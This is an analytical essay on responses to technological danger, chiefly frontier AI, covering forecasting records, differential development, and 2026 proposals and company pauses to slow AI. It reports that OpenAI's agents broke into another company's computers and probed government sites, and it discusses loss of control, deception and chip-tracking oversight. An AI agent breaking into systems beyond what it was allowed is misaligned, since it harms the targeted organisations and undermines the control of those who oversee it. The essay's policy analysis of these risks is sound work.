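The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 1%, and the median expert put it at about 6%. Their figures for extinction caused by AI were about 0.4% and 3%. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed even more. One group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds, but the answer to even one of the best questions they found could be expected to narrow the gap by only about 5%.

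By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. But as individuals they could not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median was still not clearly more accurate than extending the trend. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities.

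AI was the great exception to the groups' equal accuracy. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
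| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models would improve, so the true figure is probably closer to the 2 to 1 or 4 to 1 of a single row. Both groups were too optimistic about some other technologies, expecting far cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon dioxide captured from the air than the world had achieved by 2024.

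In 2026 the institute found that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its newer panel was still substantially underestimating AI progress. Anyone planning around the median expert's forecast should allow for less time than it implies.

This does not show that the higher extinction estimates are right. The institute found practically no correlation between people's accuracy on the near-term questions and their views on long-term risk. Humanity's survival so far is also hardly any evidence about which estimates are right. If the extinction risk by 2100 is 6%, spread evenly over time, humanity had a 99.7% chance of surviving the first four years, compared with 99.95% if the risk is 1%. Even survival to 2100 would be only about 5% more likely under the lower estimate.

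### When looking ahead has worked

People judge a danger better when they can say exactly how the harm would happen. Bethe and his colleagues could calculate a ratio, and the NIH scientists could give bacteria to mice, so both groups could find out that the fear was wrong. Forecasters who argue about a single probability for the whole century have nothing comparable to check. A specific mechanism makes a false alarm easier to discover, but it does not make the danger real, as Asilomar showed.

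It also helps if few people have to cooperate. One government controlled the atomic test, and in 1974 Berg's committee included several leaders of a small field. Few laboratories could attempt a mirror cell today, but BBC Science Focus quotes the UN board's warning that progress could reduce the cost and increase "the range of actors" who might try. A voluntary agreement that is enough now could therefore fail later, even if everyone who made it keeps to it.

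The harm from delay must also be small compared with the danger. Suppose a catastrophe would do as much harm as a technology does good in a thousand years. A seven-month pause is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 0.06 percentage points, while a twenty-year ban has to lower it by two points. Berg's colleagues could stop a few experiments briefly and continue with the rest, and the opponents of mirror bacteria are asking people to give up something hardly anyone needs. Frontier AI fits less well because, although only a few companies can build the largest models, each has a lot to lose by waiting.

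### Signs that it is failing

Foresight fails if nobody who receives the forecast can act on it. Before a study begins, its sponsors should be able to name the person who could stop or change the project, and the result that would make that person do so. The ignition calculation may not pass this test, since the people who did it were also trying to build the bomb in wartime.

A warning that no event could contradict is another bad sign. Jonas's preference for the bad forecast makes this fault easy to miss, because someone who predicts disaster can always say it is still to come. Forecasters can avoid this fault by adding nearer predictions to the distant one, as in the tournament, and by saying how much each result would change their minds. If almost nothing before 2100 would change their minds, decision-makers should give their exact percentages little weight.

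Precautions also need a set date for review. NIH kept revising its rules on recombinant DNA, so laboratories did not have to work for decades under rules based on the fears of 1974. Adamala and colleagues asked for regular review of the measures against mirror life but set no timetable. Without one, the measures could stay in place longer than needed. A review could also come too late if it waits for a warning sign, since Kalra and colleagues think there would be few reliable ones before the first mirror organism.

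## How to choose between looking ahead, reordering, slowing and going on

A finding about danger is useful only if it can change what people do. They can prepare while the technology continues, reorder the work so that protective inventions arrive earlier, slow the dangerous work, or carry on at the same pace or faster. Preparing and reordering can be right even if speed adds nothing to cumulative risk. Slowing is justified only if all five premises hold. Carrying on makes sense if one of them fails or if restraint would do more harm than the danger.

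### Looking ahead without slowing

People who choose this response monitor what a technology can do, test each version for dangerous abilities, and agree in advance on what to do if a test goes badly. They need to believe only that new dangers keep arriving and that safeguards won't appear in time by themselves.

For AI, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for developers to publish summaries of their test results and regular risk reports, and to use independent evaluators. California and New York already require some of this. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants outsiders to test models in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. A government agency could then block a model that posed an unacceptable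 risk.

A usable trigger specifies a measurement, a level, an action and the person who has to take it. The level must be well below the dangerous one, because capability keeps growing between tests and during the response. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, tests are three months apart and a response takes a year, capability can grow about 18-fold between the last reassuring test and a working safeguard. People would then have to act when a model had reached only about an eighteenth of the dangerous level, and many of them would think the alarm absurd at that point.

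Triggers also fail when the people they bind can rewrite them. A commitment in law would be harder to change than a company's own policy. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as requiring extra safeguards when models reach certain thresholds. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

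Even a binding trigger works only if there is some warning. Ord told Rob Wiblin in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) that five years of AI progress in a single year could happen without the smaller failures people usually learn from. In that case, looking ahead may have to include a way of slowing down.

### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom proposed differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002), which means holding back dangerous technologies and advancing beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. This can help even if every invention arrives eventually, because it changes which ones come first. The strategy depends on technology being dangerous and on safeguards that would otherwise come late. It also requires people to recognise a protective invention before it exists.

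In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues distinguished three ways in which one technology can reduce the risk from another. Safety technologies make the dangerous technology itself safer, as a containment building does for a nuclear reactor. Defensive technologies limit the harm it does, as vaccines limit the harm from a germ. Substitutes provide the same benefit without the danger, as solar panels can when they replace coal.

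Someone who wants to sort technologies in this way could proceed as follows:

1. Describe the harm and exactly how it would come about.
2. List the inventions that would make it easier and those that would make it harder.
3. For each one, ask what would happen if everybody had it, including attackers.
4. Estimate when each will arrive, and how far money or rules could change the date.
5. Pay for protective inventions that would otherwise come late, and restrict dangerous ones that few people need.

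Methods for making viruses more transmissible, for example, bring an engineered airborne virus closer. Better air filters, and ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in occupied rooms, make such a virus less dangerous and give an attacker almost nothing useful. Vaccine research is harder to classify because knowing how a virus escapes immunity can help someone design either a vaccine or a more dangerous virus.

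If the virus becomes possible in 10 years and clean indoor air is widespread in 15, people are exposed for five years. At a hazard of 1% a year, that adds 0.05 to cumulative risk. Bringing clean air forward by three years and delaying the virus by one would cut the exposure to one year and the added risk to 0.01. Doubling the speed of everything would shorten the gap only to two and a half years, and halving the speed would lengthen it to ten.

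Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the idea a more optimistic form in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wants technology to advance quickly, but in directions that favour defence, such as cleaner air and more secure software. The "d" also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic", because he doesn't want safety to depend on whoever is in charge. This condition rules out Bostrom's surveillance system, even if it would protect people well.

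Buterin doubts that defence alone will be enough against superintelligent AI. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested building the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, as a last resort. He therefore wants faster technological progress in general, but also a way to slow AI.

The usual objection to reordering is that many technologies serve both attack and defence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-built AI to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. But an AI that finds flaws in software helps thieves as well as owners, and owners have to repair every computer because a thief needs only one that is unrepaired. If owners get the tool three months before thieves do, they can fix many of the flaws first. For such a technology, deciding who gets access and when is more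 useful than calling it good or bad.

People can also change the order of work within a field. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says AI companies should have automated other people's jobs first and their own last. They are doing the opposite, which speeds up AI before the rest of society has adjusted. Ord would immediately ban AI that reasons in a form people cannot read. He compares this to human cloning, where he thinks nobody has to watch every laboratory because most researchers don't want to do it.

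### The 2026 proposals to slow AI

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, including those of chief executives and chief scientists (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). The letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*), so it is closer to foresight than to restraint.

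The same month, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. They recommend Plan A, a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Amodei asked for a slower pace in September and proposed a law in November. Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause, because "pause" suggests that work will resume automatically, while a moratorium lasts until society finds a compelling reason to lift it.

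| Proposal | Length | Trigger, and what ends it | Verification | Use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | None given | None given | Asks governments to develop it | Preparing to slow down later |
| Amodei | Perhaps a year or two in all | Starts now; companies must meet safety thresholds before going further | Outside evaluators with access like that of employees | Research on alignment (making AI pursue the intended goals), testing and security |
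| Plan A | About a decade | Starts with a US–China deal; the limits last until people can trust the AI | Chip tracking, audited data centres and published research | Alignment research by human-level AI, and spreading the benefits |
| Ord's moratorium | No fixed end | Where to draw the line is undecided; ends when society chooses | Inspections, chips that report their location, or matched cuts in computing power | Establishing that superintelligence is safe and that people want it |

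In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he now supports slowing down after rejecting the idea earlier. He says a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time could not act coherently or deceive anyone, so researchers could not have studied the failures that worry them today. On this view, when to slow down depends on whether researchers can study those failures in the models they have.

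His legal speed limit would bar a powerful new model from helping to develop its successors for 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period. If each model is built mainly by the one before it, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. That would stop the loop from speeding up without limit. The wait would do much less if older models could do most of the work in the meantime, or if each generation brought a bigger improvement.

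Plan A depends on computer chips being hard to hide. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the plan's designers expect the two governments to trace 98.5% of existing chips through sales records and data centres' heavy power use. Each side would then inspect the other's chips. AI would advance under a shared limit until the mid-2030s, when development would stop at about the level of the best human experts. Those systems would work on alignment under close guard. If they failed, the pause could continue.

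The designers also want to limit the wait, partly because treaties don't always last. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might produce a dangerous AI after a little over a decade, and as hardware improves, smaller groups could eventually do the same. The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would still be about 15% if it did.

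A moratorium could become permanent if the condition for lifting it is never met. Ord thinks it would be extraordinarily hard to justify building superintelligence if less than half of humanity wanted it. Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* describes a similar call to stop work until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely. Experts may never reach that consensus. Some people would welcome a permanent ban, including Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, who have proposed a US law that would outlaw superintelligent AI for good.

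### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. In response, OpenAI paused parts of its work on frontier models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.

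In September OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The pause had a condition for ending instead of a date. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that training would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first major stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Amodei would extend it if progress on security and alignment was too slow. The company also paused new frontier releases until it could better detect misuse. But Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that it had released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude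 Mythos 5.2, earlier in November.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop part of its work for weeks without a law forcing it to. The immediate commercial cost may also be bearable, since Anthropic's shares rose about 5% on the day it announced the delay. But one day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been public for only about a week.

It is much less clear how much the time improved safety. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic had found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. That suggests there was useful work to do, but we can't tell from the number of problems how much risk fixing them removes. Six weeks is also short. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 30% in six weeks.

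Not everyone else stopped either. By Freedom Bunker's count, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and encouraging others to race, even as it tries to improve their standards. Six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October with access similar to employees', so outsiders can at least check some of what the company says it has done.

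### Objections to slowing

A company that slows down alone may fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to prisoners who would all gain from cooperating but each fear being the only one to do so. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. One company can therefore slow down for a few months before a rival overtakes it, and the American industry as a whole can slow down for perhaps a year.

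Kokotajlo thinks the United States has more room to slow down than it seems, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress and would slow down too. He would regulate American companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while restricting its access to advanced chips. The restriction protects the American lead but makes it harder to persuade China to sign an agreement. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

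Progress may also jump when a pause ends. If half of AI progress comes from more computing power and half from better methods, a two-year pause that stops only the work on methods loses one year of progress. New data centres still add the computing power for the other year's worth. Developers might use it within three months of the pause ending, making that year's progress four times as fast as before. If the exponent ζ introduced earlier is 2, the transition risk from that progress is also four times as high, unless people have learned enough during the pause to make up for it.

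Plan A is meant to prevent this by making the new computing power easy to destroy. The United States might build data centres in Mongolia and China might build them in Canada, so each could disable the other's if the deal collapsed. Ord would consider limiting the companies that make chipmaking equipment. Both measures would make a slowdown safer, but they would also make it far more intrusive than a halt to training.

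Control over the pace of AI is a form of power. The post *AI pause will likely backfire* warns that a worldwide moratorium would need a global government that would itself be worrying, and Tabarrok made a similar argument about surveillance. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told Amodei's supporters to worry about the regulator and about large companies writing rules that keep out small ones. Plan A addresses part of this concern. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others check, and several companies could reach the same level, but two governments would still decide how capable everyone's AI could be.

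Chip controls also have a limit. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic argues that researchers may discover a method so efficient that a dangerous AI could run on modest hardware, and wants to restrict what they can publish. One reply is that this secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. If the critic is right about the method, counting chips would give false confidence, and publishing research, as Plan A requires, could make things worse.

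Slowing also delays cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so Amodei knows what he is asking other families to accept. Astral Codex Ten replies that Plan A would hardly feel slow, since Plan A predicts faster economic growth than most technology enthusiasts do. That reply holds only if the plan is right about AI's potential. If AI turns out to be much weaker, a slowdown would delay fewer benefits, but there would also be less danger to avoid.

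### Going on, or speeding up

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen rejected restraint altogether in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argued that technology is the main source of lasting growth, that growth improves nearly everything people care about, and that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology causes. He also argued that AI could save lives, and called deaths from slowing it down "a form of murder". He named existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas he was fighting.

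Andreessen is right that delay can kill people, but by the same reasoning, it is wrong to launch a technology that kills people whom waiting would have saved. Choosing between delay and launch therefore requires an estimate of each risk, which his manifesto doesn't include. His claim that technology can solve every problem is close to Deutsch's, but it leaves out Deutsch's qualification that the solution has to come in time.

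President Trump refuses to slow AI because of rivalry between states. Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". If a rival would otherwise build the same AI less carefully, going on could be the safer choice. But winning is useful only if the winner can control what it has built. Ord adds that if one country came close to an AI that could neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons, the rival would have a strong reason to attack first.

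Officials have restricted AI companies even while refusing a slowdown. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, similarly thinks that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would limit misuse by customers, but it would not prevent an accident inside a company or stop the company from using a secret model to build a stronger one.

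Growth models support the claim that a broad slowdown can raise total risk where a targeted rule would not, which is narrower than Andreessen's claim. For example, 50 years of progress might carry a state risk of 0.1% a year, plus a transition risk of 2% from one dangerous line of research, for a total of about 7%. Halving the speed of all technology would stretch the same progress over 100 years and double the state risk to 10%. Even if the slowdown also halved the transition risk to 1%, the total would rise to 11%. Banning only the dangerous research would lower the total to 5%, as long as the ban worked and the research would not have reduced other risks.

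With ζ at 2, halving the general pace lowers total risk only if transition risk is more than twice as large as state risk. This is a good argument against slowing science as a whole. It is harder to apply to AI, which is one technology but may come to drive progress in most others. As people rely more on AI for research in medicine, energy and defence, slowing AI becomes more like slowing science as a whole.

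### From findings to responses

The best response depends on what people have found out about the particular danger.

| Finding | What it supports | What it counts against | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly state risk | Ending the dangerous condition sooner, by treaty or by protective inventions | A general slowdown | Evidence that the next stage is worse and has no safe exit |
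| Mainly transition risk | Testing before each step, slowing down if that makes steps safer, and forgoing steps few people need | Racing through the steps | Evidence that the risk of each step doesn't depend on pace |
| Safeguards lagging | Triggers agreed in advance and protective inventions first, then slowing if the lag remains too long | Waiting for proof of harm | A response that takes less than one doubling time |
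| Delay that teaches nothing | Reordering, or permanent restraint if the danger is great enough | A temporary pause | Research whose results could change the decision to launch |

For advanced AI, the row on transition risk is probably the most relevant, because much of the feared danger comes from introducing systems that people can't control. A rough formula for how much one year's slowdown would lower cumulative risk is

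reduction = P·(s·f − j) − h

None of the inputs is well established.

| Input | Value used here | How uncertain it is |
|---|---|---|
| P, the transition risk from AI without a slowdown | 0.10 | A judgement, close to Ord's estimate for AI |
| f, the share of that risk the year removes where developers slow down | 10% | A guess, because nobody has measured it |
| s, the share of frontier development that slows down | 50% | A guess that depends on rivals and verification |
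| j, the share added by side effects, such as a jump afterwards or a careless rival taking the lead | 2% | A guess |
| h, the risk from other dangers during the extra year | 0.001 | An assumption, because estimates of the present hazard vary widely |

The result is 0.10 × (0.05 − 0.02) − 0.001, or 0.002, so the year of delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points. If only a fifth of frontier development slows down, the risk rises by 0.1 points instead. The delay breaks even when 30% of development slows down. If a year of delay removes 5% of the risk instead of 10%, at least 60% of development has to slow down. If it removes less than 3%, even a worldwide slowdown does more harm than good.

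If everyone takes part and the other values stay the same, the reduction is 0.7 points. That also just passes Bostrom's test for people who count only those now alive and expect superintelligence to abolish most deaths from ageing. At today's actual death rate, his test requires a reduction of about 0.6 points for each year of delay.

An enforceable agreement could raise s. Companies could begin to estimate f by planting faults in models and recording how many their safety tests catch before and after a pause.
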